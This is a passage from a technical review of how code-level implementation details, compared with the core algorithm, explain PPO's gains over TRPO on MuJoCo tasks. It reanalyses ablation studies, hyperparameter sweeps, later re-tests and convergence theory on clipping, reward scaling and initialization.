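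The table gives the mean reward of each program, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Each estimate comes from at least 80 agents.

| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with details | 3,292 (3,157 to 3,426) | 2,513 (2,391 to 2,632) | 806 (785 to 827) |
| PPO without details | 2,735 (2,602 to 2,866) | 2,142 (2,008 to 2,279) | 674 (656 to 695) |
| TRPO with details | 3,050 (2,976 to 3,126) | 2,466 (2,381 to 2,549) | 1,030 (979 to 1,083) |
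| TRPO without details | 2,791 (2,709 to 2,873) | 2,043 (1,948 to 2,136) | 586 (576 to 596) |

With the implementation details included, the group's own PPO code scored within 10% of the Baselines benchmark on Walker2d and Hopper, so it was a reasonable reproduction. The group had reason to check, because a colleague they thank, Chloe Hsu, had found a bug in their first PPO and TRPO code.

The full PPO program beats plain TRPO on all three tasks, by 501, 470 and 220 points. Without the details, PPO is slightly behind TRPO on Walker2d, and its lead on Hopper is within the noise. When both methods use the details, they tie on Hopper, PPO leads on Walker2d, and TRPO leads on Humanoid by 224 points.

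Engstrom and colleagues summarized the table with two measures. Write $P_1$ and $P_0$ for PPO's score with and without the details, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ for TRPO's. Their average algorithmic improvement (AAI) and average code-level improvement (ACLI) are

$$\text{AAI} = \max\{|P_1 - T_1|,\ |P_0 - T_0|\}, \qquad \text{ACLI} = \max\{|P_1 - P_0|,\ |T_1 - T_0|\}.$$

On Walker2d, switching between PPO and TRPO changes the score by 242 points with the code-level details and by 56 without them, so the algorithmic measure (AAI), which takes the larger change, is 242. Adding the details changes PPO's score by 557 and TRPO's by 259, so the code-level measure (ACLI) is 557. The published AAI and ACLI are 99 and 421 on Hopper (the means in the table give an ACLI of 423) and 224 and 444 on Humanoid. ACLI is therefore about two to four times AAI across the three tasks.

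Despite their names, the two measures aren't averages. Each is the larger of two differences, which inflates it. Both measures ignore the sign of the differences, which matters most on Humanoid, where the 224 points credited to the algorithm are the amount by which TRPO outscored PPO. The measures also aren't shares of PPO's gain, because on Walker2d they add up to 799, while the gain was 501.

### Splitting the gap

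The four means allow a split that does add up, though Engstrom and colleagues did not calculate it and the arithmetic here is not theirs. There are two ways to get from plain TRPO to the full PPO program. On Walker2d, one can change the algorithm first, which takes the score from 2,791 to 2,735, a loss of 56. Adding the details then brings 557. Or one can add the details first, for a gain of 259, and then change the algorithm, for a gain of 242. The algorithm's contribution is thus −56 or +242, depending on the order. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a fair split takes the average of both:

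$$\text{algorithm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(P_1 - T_1) + (P_0 - T_0)\right], \qquad \text{details} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(P_1 - P_0) + (T_1 - T_0)\right].$$

| Task | PPO's lead over plain TRPO | Algorithm, if changed first | Algorithm, if changed last | Algorithm, average | Details, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | −56 | +242 | 93 | 408 |
| Hopper | 470 | +99 | +47 | 73 | 397 |
| Humanoid | 220 | +88 | −224 | −68 | 288 |

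The details account for a little over 80% of PPO's lead on Walker2d and Hopper. On Humanoid they account for more than 100% of it, because changing the algorithm lowered the score on average across the two orders in which the changes can be made.

Noise in all four means affects these shares. If the means are independent, combining their intervals gives a margin of roughly ±110 points for Walker2d and Hopper and ±30 for Humanoid. The algorithm's share on Walker2d and Hopper could then be anywhere from zero to about 200 points. The details' share is well above zero on every task.

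The split also shows an interaction between algorithm and task that is not visible in the totals. The details added more to PPO than to TRPO on Walker2d (557 against 259), but far more to TRPO than to PPO on Humanoid (444 against 132), so no single number for their value holds across algorithms. An average over three tasks would also be little help in predicting a fourth.

### How well the argument holds up

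Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the choice of algorithm does not seem to affect reward significantly once one fixes whether the details are present. Their table does not support this as a general claim. With the details, the reward intervals for PPO and TRPO are far apart on Humanoid and narrowly apart on Walker2d. Without the details, the intervals are also apart on Humanoid. The weaker claim that the details mattered more than the algorithm fits the numbers much better.

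The comparison still depends on how they tuned the four programs, and some searches were wider than others. For PPO they copied the details from Baselines and searched over the value network's learning rate, the clipping limit and the learning-rate schedule. For TRPO with details, the search also covered which details to use and how the KL limit should change. For PPO without details, it seems to have covered only learning rates. A wider search usually finds a higher score, so TRPO with details probably scored somewhat too high next to PPO, and PPO without details somewhat too low next to TRPO. Both errors would make the algorithm's share of the gain look smaller than it is.

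Suppose the wider search raised the score of TRPO with details and the narrower one lowered the score of PPO without details. Correcting both errors would raise the algorithm's share by half their sum and lower the details' share by the same amount. The shares would be equal if the errors totaled 315 points on Walker2d, 324 on Hopper and 356 on Humanoid. For Walker2d and Hopper, that is between a tenth and a sixth of a typical score, which tuning might plausibly produce. On Humanoid it is at least a third of any program's score, which seems much less likely. Giving every program the same search budget would settle this, but the paper does not include that experiment.

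The winning settings also differ in ways unrelated to the nine details. On Humanoid, TRPO with details used $\lambda = 0.85$ for its advantage estimates, while the other three programs used 0.95, so some of its 1,030 points may come from $\lambda$. The settings for PPO with details list a gradient-clipping limit of −1 on all three tasks, which presumably means clipping was off. If so, PPO with details lacked one of the nine details. The four-program comparison therefore measures the combined effect of details and settings that varied slightly between programs.

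The scores on Humanoid are also low, with none of the four programs passing 1,100 points. In the later study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which used an earlier version of the task, the best 5% of randomly drawn configurations averaged more than 1,600 points across all of training. A comparison of four weak programs may not hold for programs that learn to run.

### PPO without its clip

If implementation details produce most of PPO's gains, PPO might not need its clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by setting the clipping limit so high that the ratio of new to old action probabilities was effectively never clipped, and searching for the combination of details that worked best without clipping.

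| Task | PPO | PPO without clipping | Policy learning rate, PPO | Policy learning rate, without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 (2,701 to 3,024) | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 (2,316 to 2,424) | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 (798 to 869) | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

They describe the difference between PPO and the unclipped program as small. That is fair for Humanoid and defensible for Hopper, where the intervals overlap. On Walker2d, the unclipped program trails by 425 points, or 13%, and the top of its interval is well below the bottom of PPO's. PPO's lead over plain TRPO on that task was 501 points.

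The unclipped program was also tuned with a broader search. PPO with a very large clipping limit is the same as the unclipped program, so a thorough search over PPO's settings could never do worse than one without clipping, as they acknowledge in a footnote. When the unclipped program did better, as on Humanoid, the reason must be noise or PPO's narrower search. Clipping probably helped where the unclipped program did worse despite its broader search, as on Walker2d.

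Even so, the experiment adds to the PPO paper's 2017 test, in which removing the clip while holding everything else fixed gave an average score below zero. Here the unclipped program learned well, with best policy learning rates between 5 and 7.5 times smaller than PPO's. The clip probably allows larger steps than an unclipped objective does. On Hopper and Humanoid, the program with the details but no clip scored clearly higher than the one with the clip but no details (2,371 against 2,142, and 831 against 674). On Walker2d it scored 132 points higher, but the intervals overlap.

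### Sampling 50 choices at random

A factorial design doubles with each added detail, so it cannot cover a whole program. Andrychowicz and colleagues, at Google Research, wrote a single program with more than 50 choices as settings, and confirmed that with the Baselines settings it performed about as well as the PPO paper reported. They then sampled combinations of settings instead of running them all.

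Drawing all 50 choices at random does not work, because one badly scaled setting is enough to stop an agent from learning, and with that many draws a bad one is almost certain. They therefore sorted the choices into eight groups: policy losses, network architecture, normalization and clipping, advantage estimation, training setup, the handling of time steps, optimizers, and regularization. In each experiment they drew one group's settings at random and held the rest at a base configuration close to PPO's defaults. They also drew the learning rate in every experiment, since they expected it to interact with almost everything. They ran 2,000 or 4,000 random configurations per group on each of five tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant, and Humanoid.

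They trained three agents per configuration and tested each one every 100,000 steps. An agent's score is its average over those tests, so it reflects both how fast the agent learned and how good its final policy was. A configuration's score is the median of its three agents' scores.

They judged each choice by how well the program can perform under each setting. For example, of 2,000 configurations on a task, about 1,000 use observation normalization and 1,000 do not. They compared the 95th percentile score of each half, which is the score of its 50th-best configuration. Someone who tries 20 random configurations from one half has a 64% chance of finding at least one that reaches its 95th percentile, so the comparison approximates what a programmer who can try only a modest number of configurations would get. An average over all configurations would mostly measure how often each half fails.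 As a second check, they counted how often each setting appeared among the top 5% of configurations.

### Which choices mattered

Their biggest surprise was how much the initial policy mattered. Just giving the policy network's last layer much smaller initial weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. The spread of the untrained policy's actions mattered too, and a standard deviation of 0.5 did best on every task except Hopper. The scale of the value network's last layer and the rest of the initialization scheme made little difference, except that two common schemes did worse. Baselines already multiplies the last policy layer's initial weights by 0.01, so the finding matters most to people who rebuild PPO from its paper, which leaves that factor out.

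Observation normalization was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalizing the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and clearly hurt on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues are not sure why normalizing these targets matters so much. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch had little effect. Gradient clipping helped slightly at any threshold. PPO-style clipping of the value loss hurt performance at every threshold they tried.

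Several details that look important in the code did not matter on these tasks. The study sampled Adam's epsilon from six values between 0.000000001 and 0.0001, a range that includes the PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baselines defaults, and found no difference. Handling timeouts correctly also made no difference, probably because episodes can run for 1,000 steps before timing out. Neither result is strong evidence about Atari or tasks with short time limits.

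PPO's policy loss did better than the others on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The alternatives included the plain policy gradient, V-trace (a loss that corrects for data from a slightly older policy) and two losses that weight actions by their advantages. The settings of each loss were also sampled at random, which could have put losses that need careful tuning at an unfair disadvantage. With each loss at its best settings, PPO stayed clearly ahead on Ant and Humanoid and among the leaders on the other three tasks. Its lead on Ant and Humanoid is more convincing because its 2017 settings had not been tuned on either task.

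The base configuration weakens some of these findings. It normalizes value targets, which the study itself found hurts performance on Walker2d, and clips the value loss, which it found hurts performance in every environment. In the policy-loss experiment, the best Walker2d configuration scored 1,351 and the 95th percentile was 565. In the normalization experiment, which varied value-target normalization and turned value clipping off, those figures were 2,371 and 1,564. The study therefore compared policy losses on Walker2d while two other settings were hurting performance. Sampling within groups detects interactions inside a group but misses those between groups.

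### Where the two studies agree and clash

The studies overlap on four tested details and on the policy objective.

| Choice | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Significant effect, tested as one package | Scale of the last policy layer matters a lot, the rest little | Agree; the later result is more specific |
| Value-loss clipping | Not among the details with a significant effect | Harmful at every threshold | Agree that it brings no gain |
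| Learning-rate decay | Needed for the highest rewards | Small gains on four of five tasks, 15% on Ant | Clash over size |
| Scaling of rewards or value targets | Reward scaling needed for the highest rewards | Target normalization crucial on Humanoid, harmful on Walker2d | Agree on Humanoid, clash on Walker2d |
| Observation normalization | Listed, never tested alone | Crucial on four of five tasks | Only one test |
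| Policy objective | Matters less than the details | PPO's loss first or near first on all five tasks | Apparent clash |

The two studies may disagree about learning-rate decay because they scored agents differently. Engstrom and colleagues compared final rewards, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged rewards over the whole run. Decay makes the steps smaller towards the end of training, so most of its benefit should come late and have little effect on that average. Neither group scored its agents both ways, so this explanation is untested.

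The two groups may disagree on Walker2d because they tested different operations. Reward scaling changes the rewards, while target normalization changes the value network's targets by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Andrychowicz and colleagues note in a footnote that they also disabled value clipping for this experiment, to keep it from interacting with the normalization, and that this difference might alone explain the disagreement. If so, whether normalization helps or hurts depends on whether value clipping is on.

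The two studies disagree less about the policy objective than they seem to, and their findings can both be true because they compared different methods. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not test TRPO itself, so their results don't show how much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from the details. They compared PPO's loss with five others, three of which also restrain the policy. The other two, the plain policy gradient and V-trace, scored poorly, and they concluded that some restraint is crucial when a program reuses its data. Engstrom and colleagues compared two methods that both restrain the policy and found that the kind of restraint mattered less than the details.

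The results for unclipped PPO are harder to reconcile. For a single action, the gradient of the unclipped objective is $\rho_t \hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. V-trace uses the same expression but replaces $\rho_t$ with the smaller of $\rho_t$ and a cap, which Andrychowicz and colleagues set between 1 and 2. V-trace is therefore nearly the same as the unclipped objective when $\rho_t$ is below the cap, yet it was one of the two worst losses on every task. The learning rates could explain part of the contrast. The unclipped program's best policy rates were between 0.00002 and 0.00007, and only the lowest of the five rates in the random draw, 0.00003, falls in that range. The unclipped program was also tuned in its other details, while V-trace ran with PPO's.

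People who cite the two studies often drop these qualifications. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says PPO without clipping "performs indistinguishably from the full algorithm", which is wrong for Walker2d. It also says the larger study found that observation normalization, orthogonal initialization and learning-rate decay explain most of the variance, but in that study Andrychowicz and colleagues called only observation normalization crucial. They described learning-rate decay as "of secondary importance" and found that orthogonal initialization did about as well as most other schemes. The survey also states that omitting any of the 37 details in the ICLR Blog Track post materially changes the results, but the post contains no ablations to support this.

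### Later re-tests

Researchers have since repeated parts of both experiments, and not all the results support the view that the details produce the gains. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) trains a variant of PPO to generate discrete objects such as DNA sequences and small molecules. To find out why an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues had reported different results for TRPO, the researchers ran TRPO with Niu's settings and again with the same advantage estimator and value-network training as their PPO variant. The PPO variant beat both, so it kept an advantage even when TRPO shared these important details. When they tested the remaining differences from the earlier paper on a grid task, a parameter of the reward mattered most, followed by the depth of the policy network, the batch size and the size of the grid. Under some of these settings the two methods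 learned at more similar speeds.

TRPO also did worse than PPO on every task in *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), but this is weak evidence. The comparison used three seeds, and TRPO made one policy update per batch while PPO made ten passes over the same data. The paper attributes TRPO's slower learning to that single update. TRPO usually makes one update per batch, so it is arguable whether this is part of the algorithm or a detail the comparison failed to equalize.

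Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that a KL penalty reproduces the gradient of PPO's clipped objective exactly if its weight can differ from action to action. The weight is zero wherever the clip lets the gradient through, and $-\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, minus the probability ratio times the advantage, wherever the clip blocks it. For example, if an action has an advantage of +2 and its ratio has reached 1.3, past the limit of 1.2, the weight is −2.6. The penalty adds the weight divided by the ratio to the advantage, which gives 2 − 2.6/1.3 = 0, so the action contributes nothing to the gradient, just as under the clip. On five MuJoCo tasks, Colletti and Holzinger could not distinguish the training curves of the two programs.

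The result is not very deep, because the weight is whatever number cancels the gradient. For good actions it is negative, so the "penalty" pushes in the opposite direction from an ordinary one. But the result matters for the 2017 comparison between clipping and KL penalties, and for later ones like it, because those experiments compared a weighting rule that switches on abruptly at the clipping limit with one that gives every action the same weight. None of the 2020 studies compared the two directly. Andrychowicz and colleagues added KL penalties on top of PPO's clip and found little benefit, but they did not test PPO with the penalty alone. Colletti and Holzinger cite later work in which PPO with a KL penalty matched or beat clipping outside the usual MuJoCo setup.

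Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, challenged the finding that the plain policy gradient performs poorly. They updated the policy once per batch but the value network up to 100 times. With 50 or more value updates, the plain method matched PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and beat it on Ant and Humanoid, with five seeds per task. After five million steps, it averaged 2,602 on Hopper and 3,458 on Walker2d, compared with PPO's 1,965 and 2,528.

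This points to a gap in the earlier sampling experiment. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the number of passes over the data, but each pass trained both networks. One pass may leave the value network undertrained, while ten push an unrestrained policy too far. In their comparison of policy losses, they never trained the value network for longer than the policy, which is what made the plain method work.

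The comparison put PPO at a disadvantage, though. Wang and colleagues gave the plain method a learning rate of 0.0007 on four of the five tasks but left PPO at 0.0003 on all of them. When they gave PPO larger minibatches and two passes instead of ten, it did significantly better on Ant and Humanoid, the two tasks where it had lost. Their default PPO also ran without reward scaling, learning-rate decay or advantage normalization, and Engstrom and colleagues had found the first two necessary for PPO's best results. Because the plain method matched a PPO that lacked some of its usual details, the experiment is better evidence that value training was a hidden variable than that PPO's extra components are useless.

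It also found a clear interaction between reward scaling and value network training. Reward scaling improved the plain method when the value network took one or ten steps per batch but made no significant difference when it took 100. Whether a study found reward scaling useful would therefore depend on how well it trained the value network.

The PPO implementation in *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) omits value clipping because earlier work found that it either harms PPO or has no effect. The implementation was meant to be a strong baseline, not a faithful copy of the original. A researcher who wants to reproduce published PPO scores would have to include value clipping, even though both programs would be called PPO.

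*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) reports a larger experiment on how much a detail's benefit depends on tuning. They ran PPO with several kinds of normalization more than 4.3 million times in Brax, a simulator with its own versions of the MuJoCo tasks. They defined sensitivity as the average score with the best settings for each task minus the average score with the best single set of settings for all tasks.

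Suppose one setting scores 0.9 on Swimmer and 0.3 on HalfCheetah, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. Choosing the better setting for each task gives an average of 0.85, while using either setting on both tasks gives 0.6. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25, and getting it requires tuning for each task.

The normalization variants that raised PPO's tuned score also raised its sensitivity, and the other variants had negligible effects on the score. This runs against the usual argument for normalization, that it makes a method easier to tune. In the four-program comparison, Engstrom and colleagues chose separate settings for each task, so the 408 points that the details add on Walker2d may shrink for someone who uses one set of defaults for every task.

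## Inside training: why small details have large effects

The sweeps and ablations show which details change the score, but not how. Part of the explanation follows from PPO's equations, and researchers have measured another part while agents trained. The remaining explanations are guesses, though some are plausible.

### The first step ignores the clip

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, wrote out the gradient of the clipped objective. For one sampled action it is

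$$I_t\,\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $I_t$ is a switch. It equals 1 while the ratio $\rho_t$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 1, and also when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction for the sign of the advantage. Otherwise it equals 0.

At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio equals 1, so no ratio is clipped and the gradient reduces to $\hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the ordinary policy gradient. A program with a clipping limit of 0.1 therefore takes the same first step as one with no clipping.

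The optimizer therefore determines the size of that step. On the first step of a run, Adam's running averages contain a single gradient, so $\hat{m} = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}} = |g|$, and each weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. The averages carry over to later batches. With the usual momentum of 0.9, nine tenths of the weighting in $\hat{m}$ belongs to earlier gradients, so the first step on a new batch mostly follows gradients from previous batches. The clip can act only from the second step on, and only by setting gradients to zero. If the first step has moved an action's ratio past the limit in the favoured direction, that action's gradient is zero and does nothing to bring the ratio back.

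The policy also affects how far a step moves the probabilities. In robot control, the policy usually draws each action from a Gaussian distribution. If a step shifts the mean by 0.1 towards an action that was two standard deviations away, the change in that action's probability density depends on the size of the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation | Ratio for that action | KL divergence between old and new policy |
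|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.22 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 2.40 | 0.125 |

The same shift in the policy pushes the probability ratio just past a limit of 1.2 early in training, when actions are widely spread, but far past it once the policy has narrowed. This is a reason to shrink the learning rate during a run, though a fixed learning rate and a fixed clip may still work well if the policy never narrows much.

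### Measurements on Humanoid

Engstrom and colleagues tracked the largest probability ratio and the mean KL divergence between successive policies on Humanoid, for TRPO and for PPO with and without the implementation details. All three exceeded PPO's ratio limit, even though both PPO versions trained on an objective built around it. All three kept the mean KL divergence below or near TRPO's limit of 0.07. The results were similar on state-action pairs that the agents had not trained on.

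These two findings are compatible. Humanoid has 17 action dimensions, and the ratio for a whole action is the product of 17 separate ratios. If an update shifts the mean by 5% of a standard deviation in every dimension, the KL divergence is only about 0.02, but roughly a sixth of the sampled actions end up with ratios above 1.2, and the largest ratio in a batch of 2,048 is about 2. Because a single action can push the maximum ratio past the limit, breaking the limit is weak evidence that an update went too far, but good evidence that the clip doesn't bound the ratio as its formula suggests.

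KL divergence rose throughout training in the version of PPO without the details, while in the version with them it peaked about halfway and then fell. A decaying learning rate would produce such a fall and is the most likely cause, but the experiment tested the details only as a group. The two versions also used different policy learning rates on Humanoid, 0.00015 with the details and 0.00009 without.

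Engstrom and colleagues made these measurements on agents with the best settings from a search. A search for high reward tends to discard settings that produce overly long steps, so the small KL divergence may be due as much to the tuning as to the algorithm. They suggest that PPO is sensitive to learning rate and momentum because of this dependence on the optimizer. The derivation makes this hypothesis likely, but they did not test it.

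### What recent theory says about clipping

*EPIC* (2026) gives a counterexample showing that the clipped objective sets no hard limit on how far the new policy can move from the old one. The old policy chooses between a good and a bad action with equal probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, both clipped terms stop changing once the new policy's probability of the bad action falls to 0.4, where the KL divergence is 0.02. At a probability of 0.01 the objective has the same value, but the divergence is 1.6, and it grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. The objective doesn't push the policy below 0.4, but momentum or the gradients of other states can.

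*Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out another gap. The clip acts only on actions the agent sampled, so the probabilities of all other actions can drift. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) interprets the clip more favourably, as a heuristic bound on total variation distance, which is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$. That distance could not exceed 0.1 if every ratio stayed within 0.2 of 1, but the Humanoid measurements show that the ratios leave that range.

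Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, set aside the connection to TRPO and treated PPO as ordinary policy gradient ascent that reuses its data. In their account the first step on each batch is a correct policy gradient step, and the error in each later step is at most proportional to the distance the weights have moved since the batch began. For $C$ batches with $K$ steps on each and a learning rate $\alpha$, they proved that the smallest squared gradient reached during training is at most

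$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\alpha C K} + \frac{1}{6}\alpha^2 (K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the best possible return, and $R$ and $G$ are constants of the problem. The first term shrinks as $K$ grows, which is the benefit of reusing data. The second is the cost. It is zero for one step per batch, and about 1,200 times larger at 320 steps than at 10. To cancel that increase, the learning rate would have to fall by a factor of about 35, so what matters is roughly the product of learning rate and number of steps. Neither number is part of PPO's headline idea.

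The theorem assumes exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a simplified clip that removes an action's gradient whenever its probability ratio leaves the clipping range in either direction. A second theorem covers sampled gradients. PPO's clip keeps the gradient when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so that the update can correct it. The result therefore applies to a close variant of PPO.

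The same analysis also showed that generalized advantage estimation puts extra weight on its longest estimate near the end of an episode. The method averages estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that fall geometrically. When few steps remain, all the weight that would have gone to longer estimates goes to the longest one available. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and ten steps left, the ten-step estimate gets 63% of the weight instead of 3%. Döring and colleagues report that a simple correction substantially improved results on Lunar Lander, a task with a large reward or penalty at the end.

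*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete analysis that covers the policy and the value network together. It assumes that the KL divergence stays within a budget, so it cannot explain why PPO's policy stays close to the old one. For a given budget, the clip adds an error term proportional to $(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the clip limit. This factor rises from 36 at a limit of 0.2 to 121 at 0.1, because a tighter clip discards more of the gradient. The analysis leaves out advantage normalization, which Su and colleagues say would need its own error term. They also state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

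### How the scale of rewards reaches the policy

In the Baselines program, changing the units of reward can affect the policy's update, even though it should not change which policy is best. This can happen because the program limits the joint gradient of the policy and value networks to a length of 0.5.

Suppose the policy's gradient has length 0.3 and the value network's has length 0.4. Their joint length is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$, so a clipping limit of 0.5 leaves both unchanged. If every reward is multiplied by 100, then early in training, when the value network's predictions are near zero, its errors grow about 100-fold and its gradient grows to about 40. The policy's gradient stays at 0.3 because the program normalizes advantages. The joint length is now about 40, so the program multiplies both gradients by 0.0125 to bring it back to 0.5, which shrinks the policy's gradient to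 about 0.004.

Advantage normalization contributes to the problem here, although it looks like protection against badly scaled rewards. Without it, the policy's gradient would also grow 100-fold, to 30, the joint length would be 50, and the limit would scale the two parts back to exactly 0.3 and 0.4. Removing one of these details in an ablation could therefore change the measured effect of the other.

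Adam offsets much of the effect of shrinking gradients. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ shrink together and the step stays the same, apart from the effect of Adam's epsilon. A Hopper policy with two layers of 64 units has about 5,100 weights, so a gradient with norm 0.004 has typical entries of about 0.00005. For entries of that size, the Baselines epsilon of 0.00001 shortens the step by about a sixth, while PyTorch's default has almost no effect.

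The protection fails when the factor changes during training. A minibatch with a large value error contributes almost nothing to the policy's running average, so the policy learns least from the experience where the value network was most wrong. When a long stretch of such errors ends, $\hat{m}$ recovers within about ten steps but $\hat{v}$ takes about a thousand, and in the meantime the policy's steps are too long. In an idealized case where the policy's gradient is constant and the factor jumps from 0.0125 back to 1, they peak at about six times their normal length.

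All of this follows from the update rules, but only experiments can show how often it matters. Programs that give each network its own optimizer and clip the gradients separately, or not at all, have no such link. OpenAI's Spinning Up code, for example, updates the two networks separately, with learning rates of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.001 for the value network. Engstrom and colleagues also used separate learning rates, and their settings suggest that gradient clipping was off for PPO. If their ablation used the same setup, reward scaling must have helped PPO in some other way.

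### Why the value network's scale matters

That other route probably runs through the value network. Andrychowicz and colleagues were "not sure why the value function scale matters that much", but suspected that it changes how fast the value network fits its targets. A rough calculation supports this. Adam cancels the scale of the gradients but not that of the targets. An agent that earns 3 points a step for a long time has a discounted return of about 300 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The last layer of a typical value network adds up 64 tanh units, each between −1 and 1, and a bias. At a learning rate of 0.0003, each weight moves by about 0.0003 per update, so the output can change by about 0.02 per update and about 6 over the 320 updates on one batch. Reaching 300 therefore takes at least about 45 batches, a tenth of a million-step run. If scaling brings the return down to 3, the network can reach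 it almost at once.

The explanation fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that reward scaling stopped helping once the value network took 100 steps per batch. It also fits an experiment in which Hsu and colleagues replaced the rolling scheme with division by a constant and lost no performance on the MuJoCo tasks. The benefit therefore comes from the size of the rewards, not from adapting the scale during the run. In Hsu and colleagues' program, scaling more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, but the value network's learning rate was only 0.00002. By the same arithmetic, the output could hardly reach 300 in a whole run at that rate, so the benefit may be larger there than in most programs.

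Hsu and colleagues have a related hypothesis, that scaling matches the rewards to the value network's initial outputs. They found that scaling smoothed the distribution of advantages early in training on the three tasks where it raised the reward most. Neither hypothesis explains why normalizing the value targets hurt performance on Walker2d in the larger study.

In a version of PPO with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, advantage normalization, which divides the advantages by their standard deviation $\sigma$, has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. Normalization therefore changes how far each update goes, and this effect varies over training because $\sigma$ fell quickly on some tasks and rose slowly on others. This may be why normalization helped on some MuJoCo tasks and hurt on others.

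### What a small last layer does

The 66% gain on Humanoid from shrinking the policy's last layer has a fairly simple mechanism. The layer computes the mean action as $W h(s) + b$, where $h(s)$ is the output of the 64 units before it. With tanh units, $h(s)$ has length at most 8, and each row of an orthogonal $W$ has length 1. At full scale, the mean for each joint can therefore lie between −8 and 8, depending on the observation. Multiplying $W$ by 0.01 narrows that range to between −0.08 and 0.08. The actions initially have a standard deviation of about 1, so their distribution is then almost the same in every state.

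An untrained network's preferences are arbitrary, so removing them does no harm and lets the agent try the same range of actions in every state. Centering the first actions on 0 with a small standard deviation also keeps most of them within bounds. The tasks accept normalized actions between −1 and 1, and the program clips the rest. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 32% of sampled actions fall outside this range; with a standard deviation of 0.5, under 5% do. Samples of 1.3 and 2.5 are both clipped to 1 and move the robot identically, but the policy gradient treats them as different actions. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that bounding actions with a tanh function did slightly better than clipping mainly because tanh makes the first actions smaller.

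The near-independence follows from algebra, and the gain is measured. Better early exploration may connect the two, but this is a conjecture, which the group used to explain why a bonus for random behaviour added nothing in their runs.

### How good the estimates are

These mechanisms operate on poor estimates of the gradient. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) approximated the true gradient on Humanoid from ten million state-action pairs and measured its cosine similarity to estimates from smaller samples. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With the roughly 2,000 pairs that standard programs use, the similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. The similarity fell as training went on and was lower on harder tasks, yet the agents kept improving.

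The value network fit its training targets well but predicted the true returns poorly, with an error of about 50% on Walker2d. This may be because the targets include the network's own earlier predictions. If every old prediction is too high by 100, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ the targets are too high by about 83, so the loss measures an error of only about 17. Yet agents trained without a value network earned almost ten times less reward, even though the network only slightly reduced the noise in the gradient at the usual sample size. Ilyas and colleagues could not explain why such a small reduction helps so much.

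They also checked whether steps that raise the objective raise the true reward. Early in training these steps did, but later they often lowered it. With far more samples, TRPO's objective matched the reward much better, but PPO's still did not. This difference is hard to attribute to the algorithms, because their PPO implementation scaled and clipped rewards and clipped observations, while their TRPO implementation did none of these.

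These measurements undercut the assumption by Su and colleagues that the best fit of the value network equals the true value function, since a network that is off by half may be far from any such fit. Adam takes shorter steps when gradients are noisy, but the noise still moves the weights. With a momentum of 0.9, steps from pure noise are about a quarter as long as steps from a consistent gradient. Details that shorten the steps further may therefore help partly by averaging out the noise, though none of these studies tested this.

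### Where the standard choices fail

Hsu and colleagues asked whether PPO's usual design choices work outside MuJoCo and Atari, and built three small problems where they fail. Each problem has a single state, so only the choice of action matters.

In the first, the reward is 1 for actions between −1 and −0.8 and pure noise elsewhere. The policy finds the peak and narrows around it, then drifts away after about ten updates and does not recover. As the Gaussian table above shows, a single action in the tail of a narrow policy can cause a long step. Clipping does not pull the policy back, but a KL penalty does, because its gradient grows as the policy moves away from the old one.

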